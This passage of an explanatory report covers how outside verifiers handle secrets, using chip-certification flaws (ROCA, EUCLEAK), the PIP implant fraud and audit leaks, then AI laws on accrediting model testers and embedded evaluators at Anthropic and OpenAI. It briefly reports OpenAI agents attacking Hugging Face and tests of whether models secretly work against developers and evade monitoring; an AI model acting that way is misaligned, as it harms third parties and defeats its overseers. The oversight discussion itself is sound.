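| Key length | Longest time on one processor core | Highest cost on rented computers |
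|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | 6 cents |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 4096 bits | 1.28 billion years | Out of reach |

The average time and cost are half as much, and an attacker can divide the work among thousands of processors. The researchers broke test keys of the two shorter lengths and estimated the time and cost for the longer ones. At the time, 2048 bits was the most common length. In a random sample of about 130,000 Estonian citizens, 55% had identity cards with vulnerable keys. The researchers also found vulnerable keys in 10 of the 41 laptops they tested.

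The library was in products certified under both Common Criteria and the US standard for cryptographic modules. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* states that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had certified the function and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. It is not entirely clear whether the evaluators could see the source code. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the library only as compiled files, even for certification. Thomas Roche, who later found another flaw in Infineon's software, writes that the laboratories do have the source code. Both could be right if the laboratory that evaluates the chip reads the source code while laboratories that evaluate cards built on the chip get only the compiled version.

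In either case the evaluators had at least as much access as the researchers, who had neither the source code nor the compiled program and worked only from keys they had generated on Infineon's cards and exported. The researchers had compared large numbers of keys from different manufacturers and noticed that Infineon's were less random than they should be. A laboratory could have generated the same keys, but it evaluates one product against a list of requirements and has little reason to compare that product's output with other manufacturers'.

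Nemec and colleagues partly blame secrecy. Common Criteria evaluators score how difficult an attack would be, and a product scores higher if its design is hard for attackers to obtain. The researchers argue that this rewards companies for hiding designs from outsiders who might find flaws, and that a flaw found later affects more devices. The vulnerable software had been in use since at least 2012. Secrecy does slow some attackers down, so certifiers may still have reason to reward it. But the researchers found this flaw without any secret information, so secrecy only delayed its discovery.

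The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in early February 2017. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020) says that Estonia heard on 30 August. Infineon says it informed its customers immediately, but Estonia bought its cards from another company, which may not have passed a warning on. *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (Estonian Information System Authority, 2018) says that vendors and international warning systems had both failed the country, and that the researchers' information let it act. Estonia had about 800,000 affected cards, which people used for nearly 5,000 public and private services. It switched the cards to elliptic-curve cryptography with a software update that people could install at home.

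Infineon replaced the function and submitted the new version for certification. But many smart cards store the library in read-only memory, so their owners had to replace the card, use an unaffected key length or import keys made elsewhere. The researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected, while the Estonian authority counted at least a billion chips.

### A flaw that survived about 80 evaluations

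Infineon's elliptic-curve software also had a flaw. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to copy the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to online accounts. Roche works at NinjaLab, a French company that tests security chips.

To sign a message, the chip picks a new random number k and combines it with its permanent secret key d:

s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod n

Here h is a digest of the message, r and s together are the signature, and n is a fixed public number. Everything except k and d can be public, so an attacker who learns k for a single signature can calculate d. The chip found k⁻¹ through a series of divisions, and the time these took depended on the numbers involved. Infineon had multiplied k by another random number to disguise it, but that number was too small.

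An attacker needs the device for only a few minutes, but has to open its case and record the electromagnetic signals from the chip. Roche estimates that suitable equipment costs about €10,000, although the oscilloscope used to record the YubiKey added about €30,000. The calculations then took about a day. Finding the flaw was much harder than using it, and the project lasted two years, with long breaks.

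Roche writes that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and "about 80 highest-level Common Criteria certification evaluations". The number is about right, since the paper's chart of Infineon's chip families adds up to 77 certification reports between 2010 and 2024. "Highest-level" is not quite right, because about a third of the certificates in the paper's appendix are for trusted platform modules, the security chips in computers, which laboratories tested against attacks one level below the top.

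If each of the 80 evaluations had even a 10% chance of finding the flaw, and they were independent, the probability that all 80 would miss it would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. So either the chance was far below 10% each time, or the evaluations were not independent. A lack of independence is probably at least part of the explanation, because many of the certificates cover successive versions of the same chip, and a laboratory that re-evaluates a product concentrates on what has changed. The BSI also issued all but two of the certificates in the appendix. A flaw that the first evaluators accepted could therefore stay accepted for years.

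Roche reported the flaw to Infineon, Yubico (the maker of the YubiKey) and the French and German authorities on 19 April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and began shipping keys with the new software in May, but owners of older keys cannot update them. Infineon had a working fix by late July. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some BSI-certified products apparently had the flaw and needed new certificates with updated software.

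NinjaLab had found the flaw without special access, but when Infineon offered it a repaired chip to check, Roche declined. Confirming that Infineon had made the change it described would have been hard without the source code, so Roche left the check to the accredited laboratories, which had access to the code.

### A certifier that announced its visits

The flaws in Infineon's software were honest mistakes, whereas Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, deceived its certifier. PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. EU law required a private certifier, called a notified body, to audit PIP's quality system, and PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German company.

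TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not examine the company's business records or test the implants. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told the police that employees had hidden the evidence before TÜV arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. By then PIP was insolvent. Schmitt argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that the company was not using approved silicone. Carbon verifiers routinely make a similar check when they compare invoices with what a factory claims to have burned.

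A German court asked the EU's highest court what the law had required of TÜV. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) summarises the answer:

- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records.
- If it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
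- Its work was meant to protect patients, but national law decided whether patients could claim compensation from it.

The second rule did little to protect patients from a competent fraud. A certifier that announces its visits and does not read the invoices is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to look further. TÜV was allowed to arrive unannounced, but doing so would have taken time and might have annoyed a paying client.

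Germany's federal court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, even though PIP may have systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest court annulled the reversal, and in 2021 the Paris court of appeal again found TÜV negligent. A certifier can therefore spend a decade not knowing whether it will have to pay, which weakens liability as a deterrent.

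The EU changed the inspection rules sooner. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least every three years and check whether a manufacturer had bought enough of the approved material for the products it had made. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation made unannounced visits compulsory at least every five years. It also generally bars a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Surprise visits should help against a fraud like PIP's, since a factory with a day's notice can move a few containers and some paperwork.

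### Vaccine files stolen from a regulator

Three well-documented leaks did not come from a laboratory or a hired inspector. In one of them, intruders broke into the European Medicines Agency in late 2020 while it was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. In a statement quoted by Security Affairs' *EMA*, Pfizer and BioNTech said the intruders had viewed documents from their application for approval. The companies had to give the agency those documents to sell their vaccine in the EU, and they had no control over how the agency stored them.

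The EMA found that the intruders had entered only one of its computer applications and had mainly looked for data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. Some of the documents appeared online, together with confidential emails between officials. The EMA said that the thieves had altered some of the emails in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Nadkar reported for Reuters that the agency later said individual emails were genuine, but the thieves had combined messages from different people and added titles. A company whose secret leaks can therefore also face a distorted version that it cannot easily correct without revealing more of the original.

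The EMA hired an outside firm to help investigate the theft and strengthen its security. A confidentiality agreement would not have prevented the theft, because no official broke one. To reduce the risk, someone independent could test the regulator's computers, as the US government does for firms that assess defence contractors. Regulators could also keep fewer copies and read the most sensitive material at the company's premises, although that would be slow for a medicines agency whose reviewers study thousands of pages over months.

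### Inspection plans leaked to the firm under inspection

The PCAOB, which oversees auditors in the US, inspects a selection of each firm's audits, and the firm is not supposed to know early which ones. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had been doing badly in these inspections. According to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), PCAOB officials disclosed the inspection plans, and KPMG partners used them to review and revise the records of audits due for inspection. Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019) explains that some of the PCAOB staff who leaked the information were looking for jobs at KPMG.

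The leaked plans were the PCAOB's own secret and revealed no company's product or process, but the leak damaged the inspections. Inspecting a sample works only if the firm has to treat every audit as one that inspectors might open. Once KPMG knew the list, it could improve the chosen files and ignore the rest, so the PCAOB could learn little from the results about KPMG's other audits. The same would happen if pollution auditors in Gujarat knew which of their readings a second team would repeat.

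KPMG dismissed several partners in 2017 after learning of the leak and reporting it to the authorities. Two years later it paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The firm had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls.

A supervisor can make such a leak less likely by choosing the sample as late as possible, showing the list only to people who need it, and recording who opens it. It also needs rules on staff who leave for the firms they inspect. Making them wait before joining would remove much of the reward for leaking, but it would make recruitment harder, because experienced auditors may not accept a job that limits where they can work next.

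### A government adviser with other clients

Peter Collins, a tax partner at PwC Australia, leaked government secrets that he had signed agreements to protect. From 2013 Australia's Treasury consulted him about planned laws to stop multinationals from avoiding tax. He passed confidential details to colleagues, and PwC used them to sell multinationals advice on how to respond to the new laws.

The Tax Practitioners Board, which registers Australian tax advisers, published its findings in January 2023. It cancelled Collins's registration, barred him from reapplying for two years, and ordered PwC to train its staff on conflicts of interest. The affair became a national scandal in May, when the Senate published internal emails showing that dozens of people had received information about the plans. PwC's chief executive resigned, and the firm sold its government consulting business for A$1. Parliament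 later raised the maximum penalty for promoting tax avoidance schemes from A$7.8 million to A$780 million.

Collins could see the plans because the Treasury wanted advice from someone who knew how multinationals arranged their taxes. He had learned this by working for multinationals, so the best-qualified adviser also had the strongest reason to misuse the information. A background check or an examination would not have excluded him. A rule against verifying one's own advice, like the one in the EU's carbon system, would not have covered the case either, because the firm sold the advice after learning the secret.

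A confidentiality agreement with one partner is weak protection if the whole firm can profit from what that partner knows. The agreement should bind the firm, and the firm should have to keep the partner's team and files separate from colleagues whose clients have an interest in the secrets. For the most valuable secrets, a government could bar the firm from selling related advice for a fixed period. Some firms would refuse the work because they would lose business, but those that accepted would have less to gain from a leak.

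### Why leaks by verifiers may never become public

None of these three leaks came from an accredited laboratory or a carbon verifier, but that is only weak evidence that such firms keep secrets well. The three leaks became public because the thieves put the vaccine files online, KPMG reported the PCAOB leak to the authorities, and the Senate published PwC's emails. If a private laboratory leaked a client's design, there would often be no such disclosure.

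A company may never learn that its secret has leaked. If it does find out, it has reasons to stay quiet, because a public complaint would worry its customers and draw attention to the secret. The laboratory would also prefer a private settlement. Even a public sanction against the laboratory may not reveal whose secret leaked or what it was.

The absence of reports proves little about how often leaks happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that laboratories carry out 1,000 evaluations and 2% lead to a leak, for about 20 leaks in total. If one victim in ten notices, and one in ten of those goes public, there is about an 82% chance that no case becomes public.

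## What AI law and proposals say about approving outside testers

As of December 2026, no government appears to accredit testers of frontier AI models, so a developer can't look up whether a testing firm is accredited to handle model weights. The EU can appoint experts to examine a model, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and California is setting up official approval for AI auditors. Most of these rules became law or took effect in the second half of 2026, so there is little evidence yet on how well they work.

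### Private certifiers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies partly on notified bodies, the same kind of private certifier that failed to notice PIP's industrial silicone. They will check some of the AI systems that the act calls high-risk, such as software that identifies people by their faces, before the maker can sell them. The European Commission's *Article 31*, a web page with the current legal text, lists the requirements. A notified body must:

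- be independent of the system's maker, the maker's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system
- stay out of designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, and sell no consultancy that might compromise its judgement
- have suitable cybersecurity, and procedures that hold its staff and subcontractors to secrecy
- carry liability insurance, unless its government accepts the liability
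- employ enough experts to judge any work it hands to others.

The rule on competitors matters for trade secrets because a verifier with ties to a competitor has a reason to leak them. Insurance might let a client claim compensation after a leak.

None of this applies to people who test frontier models. The act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and does not require them to be certified before release. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, added a list of the types of AI that countries can designate notified bodies to assess. The list has a code for systems built on general-purpose models but none for the models themselves. A country could therefore approve a firm to assess a face-recognition product built on a general-purpose model, but not to test whether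 that model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The Digital Omnibus also lets the regulator choose the verifier while the client pays. If a developer builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, and the act requires an outside assessment, the developer applies to the European Commission. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which the developer pays directly, and can take the work away at once if the body does it badly. In Gujarat the researchers also assigned the auditors, but the fees came from a central pool. The EU rule will probably cover few products, mostly biometric ones, so evidence on how well it works will come slowly.

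### Experts whom the Commission appoints

For frontier models, the EU relies on its own officials and the experts they choose. *Article 92* lets the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model if it lacks the information to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code.

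Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access may include the model weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The developer must ensure that technical restrictions do not seriously hinder the evaluation.

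The Commission can find experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them, use ordinary public procurement, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Before appointing an expert, it must consider:

- whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer
- the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months
- earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission
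- whether the expert has suitable security arrangements.

A recent contract with a developer counts against an expert but does not automatically exclude them. A strict ban would greatly shrink the field, because the organisations that know most about testing frontier models learned by working with developers. The developer may object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission can end an appointment if it develops serious doubts about the expert's independence or if the expert stops protecting secrets adequately.

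Under the regulation, the Commission appoints outside testers rather than accrediting them. Even a place on the standing list would show only that the Commission was willing to use someone for its own evaluations. The regulation does not provide for examinations, regular visits or trial evaluations like those NIST uses for cryptographic laboratories.

One provision could make theft harder to detect. The Commission may require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access to the model "to the extent necessary" to keep the evaluation honest and confidential. This is reasonable, because a developer that can read the test questions could train its next model to pass them. But a developer would also use logs to notice someone copying the weights. The quoted wording leaves room for a compromise in which the developer records the movement of large files but not the questions and answers.

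The experts' duty of secrecy comes partly from the act itself. *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires everyone involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission's July regulation extends these limits to appointed experts. For model weights, deletion is much safer than the record-keeping required of carbon verifiers, but it makes an expert's conclusions harder to check later.

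If the Commission proposes to fine a developer, the developer can see the evidence, which may include other companies' secrets. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has named in advance may read the unredacted documents. If one of them takes a job with that developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have the documents. They may still remember the secrets, but the notice helps the Commission trace the source if one leaks.

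With the amended dates from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the position is:

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31 | Notified bodies | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 78 | Confidentiality | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 92 | Evaluation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| July 2026 regulation | Access to models and choice of experts | 10 August 2026 |
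| Requirements for high-risk AI systems | What notified bodies will check | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |

The European Commission may not use Article 92 often. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes technical discussions with developers as its first choice and says it may use its powers if the discussions are not enough. Those powers include fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover and orders to withdraw a model.

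### The Code of Practice's test for evaluators

Routine outside testing in the EU comes under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission says most developers of the most advanced models have signed.

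Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to doing their own tests. An evaluator is adequately qualified if it:

- has significant expertise in the risk in question, and skill and experience in evaluating models
- has appropriate information security
- has agreed to protect any confidential commercial information it needs to see.

A developer may skip outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

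Evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and other resources. What is adequate depends on the test, and can include a version of the model with as few safety restrictions as possible, its written reasoning, or the intermediate numbers it calculates. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. This restriction is narrower than the Commission's power over logging, and developers may still record who copies which file.

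After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for further research. They can provide access through an API (an interface for sending inputs to the model and receiving its outputs), at their own premises, or on hardware they supply, so the code does not require them to hand over the weights.

Under the code, the developer decides which evaluators are qualified. The code lacks the carbon rules' detailed list of forbidden ties, and no accreditation body has assessed the evaluator beforehand. The exemption for developers that fail to find a qualified evaluator gives them a reason not to search hard, although the AI Office can ask how they searched.

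### Audits and approval in American states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover how they use outside assessors, but neither law requires an audit. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the only US AI law that requires one.

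Illinois's AI safety law will require large developers in the state to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). DLA Piper adds that the auditor must have appropriate experience, receive all the materials it needs, and follow the developer's own security and confidentiality rules. Those rules should protect the model weights, but a developer could also use them to slow down an auditor it dislikes. The law does not appear to require auditors to hold a state licence, so developers may be the first to judge whether an auditor is good enough.

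California, by contrast, plans to approve AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. The law described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence. It must also write procedures for suspending them that take account of misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. Because the agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, developers will help write the criteria for AI auditors.

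A Californian verification organisation may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The company therefore can't pay more for a favourable result, but the verifier may still hope to be hired again, which is the main problem in the studies of auditors. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and any changes in its funding. It may redact trade secrets from the report but must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

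The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the system voluntary. A developer gets little legal benefit from passing an assessment. If someone later sues over harm from the model, the court may consider the audit but does not have to treat it as conclusive. Manufacturers hardly used the FDA's private inspectors, although that program also had careful rules.

A second Californian law, signed on the same day, will require anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits to register with the state from 1 January 2029, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Under SB 813, these are audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid ties that could impair their independence, and members of the public can report misconduct. The summary mentions no test of competence, so registration identifies auditors without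 showing whether they can find flaws in a model. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would have cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

Legislators weakened the registry's rule on changing jobs. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only stops them from seeking or accepting a job during the audit. The leak of PCAOB inspection plans to KPMG is a reason to prefer the earlier rule. The earlier summaries also listed a general ban on disclosing confidential information, which the final summary does not mention. Developers will still want such a ban in their contracts.

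| Law or proposal | What it says about outside testers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Signed and since amended; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Signed in July 2026; most of it applies from January 2027, with audits in a second stage |
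| California SB 813 | Voluntary state designation of verifiers | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Compulsory registration of auditors | Signed in September 2026; registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| Virginia SB 384 | Study of verification organisations | Signed in spring 2026 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Voluntary pilot | Passed by the legislature |
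| Minnesota bill | State licence for verification organisations | Proposed |
| Great American AI Act | Federal licence for verifiers that large developers would hire | Discussion draft |

The description of the Illinois act's two stages comes from WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. Fathom (2026), an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, announced the Virginia law and later the vote in Connecticut. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August, does not list the Connecticut pilot or the licence proposed in the Minnesota Legislature among enacted laws.

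The federal draft would go furthest towards accreditation, because it would require both that a verifier be hired and that the verifier hold a government licence. Illinois so far only requires hiring a verifier, while California only provides for approving verifiers, and much of that has not yet been put into practice.

### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage and colleagues, who want private auditors to check the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions about safety, as well as its models. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would tell readers how much an audit can establish:

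| Level | How much the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and speaks mainly about a particular system | Baseline for all frontier developers; matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's word and looks at the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
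| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

The levels rate trust in an audit roughly as Common Criteria's seven levels rate trust in a security product. They also show how limited current audits are. Even an AAL-2 audit would not rule out the developer deceiving its auditor, and PIP would probably have passed an audit at AAL-1.

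Brundage and colleagues propose that the people and organisations that evaluate AI set up an accreditation programme, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the programme. It would write standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. They also recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

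Those additions matter because a supervisor alone would leave clients free to replace a strict auditor. The studies of the PCAOB suggest that supervision still improves audits, but accountants have spent decades agreeing on what correct accounts look like. A supervisor of AI auditors would have to judge their work without that kind of agreement. It would also see many developers' secrets in the auditors' files, and supervisors can leak, as PCAOB staff have done.

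Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models and would gain if audits became compulsory. According to the paper, not every author endorses every claim. The paper's argument that developers should not check their own work fits the evidence from other industries, but outsiders should help decide who gets accredited first.

### State inspectors or competing private firms

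As in drug regulation, government inspectors would have no client to lose, and in the United States they could go to prison for leaking a secret. The EU has already given the AI Office powers similar to those the FDA has over drug factories. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. These powers apply to some AI systems, including many that developers build on their own general-purpose models.

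The usual objection to government inspectors is that governments cannot hire enough people who understand frontier models, but this is a stronger argument against relying only on inspectors than against having any. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that society does not depend entirely on the state's expertise and speed. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise at the AI Office, which suggests that they do not take this for granted. Government auditors can also do poor work, as GAO found when it reviewed the Pentagon's contract auditors. Still, a small government team that repeated some of the private auditors' tests would need far fewer people than one that did all the testing, and repeated checks were part of the reform that worked in Gujarat.

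Supporters of market-led verification want the government to set the goals and let private firms compete to check whether developers meet them. In a version Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019, AI companies would choose among private regulators licensed by the state. Competing firms could pay higher salaries than a government and would have a reason to invent faster and cheaper tests, whereas test methods fixed by statute would soon be out of date.

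The customer in this market is the developer, who may want a lenient test more than a good one. Studies of other auditors have found more leniency where there is more competition. The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if someone is likely to notice it, and the threat weakens when too many firms are lenient at once, as may have happened with carbon offsets. If the state assigned verifiers to developers, verifiers could still compete on the quality of their tests without competing to please the client.

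### Whether to accredit before the tests are settled

The British government decided against accrediting AI assessment firms for now, because accreditation needs agreed standards to assess firms against. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a plan for third-party AI assurance, its term for outside checks on AI systems of all kinds. The department compared certifying individual professionals, certifying assessment methods and accrediting the firms that use them, and thought professional certification was the best place to start. The government planned to bring together experts to write a code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, which could later support a certification scheme. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

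Early accreditation could certify weak practice. An accreditation body can check whether a tester followed a method, but if the method misses dangerous behaviour, every accredited tester will miss it too. Infineon's chips passed repeated evaluations with the same flaw. The first accredited firms would also have a reason to defend the methods they already used. The EU had a related problem when lawmakers set compliance dates for high-risk AI systems before the standards were ready and then had to postpone the dates.

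This is a good argument against accrediting a firm's ability to tell whether a frontier model is safe. It is a much weaker argument against checking the firm's owners, staff, computers and handling of secrets, because regulators have known how to do that for years. The US government already tests the networks of the firms that assess defence contractors, and it could do the same for firms that test AI models without settling any dispute about the tests. Brundage and colleagues propose separate endorsements for particular kinds of test, which an accreditation body could add as the methods matured.

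Waiting also has a drawback, because developers in Illinois will have to choose auditors whether or not anyone has accredited them. A regulator that approved testers only for security and independence would have to say so on the certificate, since customers who see "accredited" may assume that someone has checked the tests too.

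## What outside testers have been given inside AI companies

There are no accredited testers, so AI companies pick their own and negotiate terms with each one. The tester named most often is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that split off from the safety organisation ARC in 2023. Until autumn 2026, METR and similar groups did most of their model testing from outside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let some of them in, on considerably different terms.

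### Testing from outside

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes as testers of its o3 model. They received early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and final release candidates.

When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, it could use the model through an API and read its reasoning for ten business days. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 for most evaluations. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic did not pay METR. It could edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

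Testers complain that their access comes too late, as well as being too short. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months. Apollo points to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on how well a company monitors its models, which a tester cannot learn by sending the models questions.

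### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement, gives the main terms:

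- Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment teams.
- Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.
- METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.
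- METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are much better for METR than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, but a veto can still influence a tester who expects the company to use it, and readers cannot tell whether this one did.

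Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company keeps a right to review and sign off reports from firms that are new to the work, while those firms learn how its models behave, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture. When it announced the arrangement, it said this was not how payment should work. A carbon verifier's client also pays the verifier, but has no right to approve its opinion.

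METR probably had a stronger negotiating position than most testers. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it should not need fees from the companies it tests. But METR still needs the companies' permission to do its work, and it could lose the free access to models that they give it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and the passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

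| Assessor | What it examines | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it; later, the monitoring system | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
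| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests measure deception and similar behaviour well | A handful of models, selected tests, old transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, but Goodfire will also publish some of the findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It is closer to consultancy than to verification, and the carbon rules separate those two jobs.

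Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices. OpenAI must approve each team member and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

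OpenAI receives the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. This is a serious gap, because Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise during internal use. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least see whether the redactions hide something embarrassing.

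Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something, for example that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

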